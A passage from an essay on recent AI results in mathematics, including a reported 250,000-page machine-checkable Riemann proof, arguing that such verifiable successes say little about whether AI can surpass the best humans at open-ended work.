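Speed explains only part of it. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that an October result took 1 to 20 million tokens of computing. The upper figure is about 15 million words, which a person would need 1,000 hours to read, and mathematicians had spent far longer than that on the most famous of these problems. Recall probably matters more. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of responses from mathematicians, Roman Sauer wrote that two "deeply creative solutions" to very different problems both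 borrowed a construction of his from another field. A model trained on writing from every field can try ideas from other fields far more often than a specialist can.

These results refute the universal claim for proving theorems. They don't refute Chollet's claim, because his ratio divides by experience and the models learned from much more text than any mathematician could read. They are also consistent with Deutsch's view, but only barely. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, reports that the proof is more than 250,000 pages long in a form that a computer can check. At two minutes a page, a person working full time would need about four years to read it. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) calls it unreadable to humans, and reading every line would not guarantee understanding why the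 theorem is true. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in the 372 October papers could do all sorts of new things with them. Until mathematicians understand those ideas, people have the theorems but little of the insight behind them.

### Work that nobody can check quickly

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents produced.

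Mathematics is unusually well suited to machines because a proof checker gives developers a clear signal of right or wrong to train a model on. Choosing a research question or running a company gives slower and vaguer feedback. The chasm is therefore evidence about current systems and how developers train them. It can't show a ceiling that holds for all hardware, and Kapoor and colleagues themselves expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. But it does mean results in mathematics are weak evidence of whether machines can pass the best people at open-ended work.

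Open-ended tests may also fail to show it if a machine pulls ahead of humans. Human reviewers can reward only quality they can recognise, so a paper far beyond them might score no better than a very good one, or worse. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue more generally against placing AI on a single scale of intelligence. On their account, neither an excellent result on one kind of task nor an odd mistake is enough to show whether an AI has broad ability. If they are right, the ceiling could be just above human level for some abilities and very far above it for others, and each would need its own evidence.
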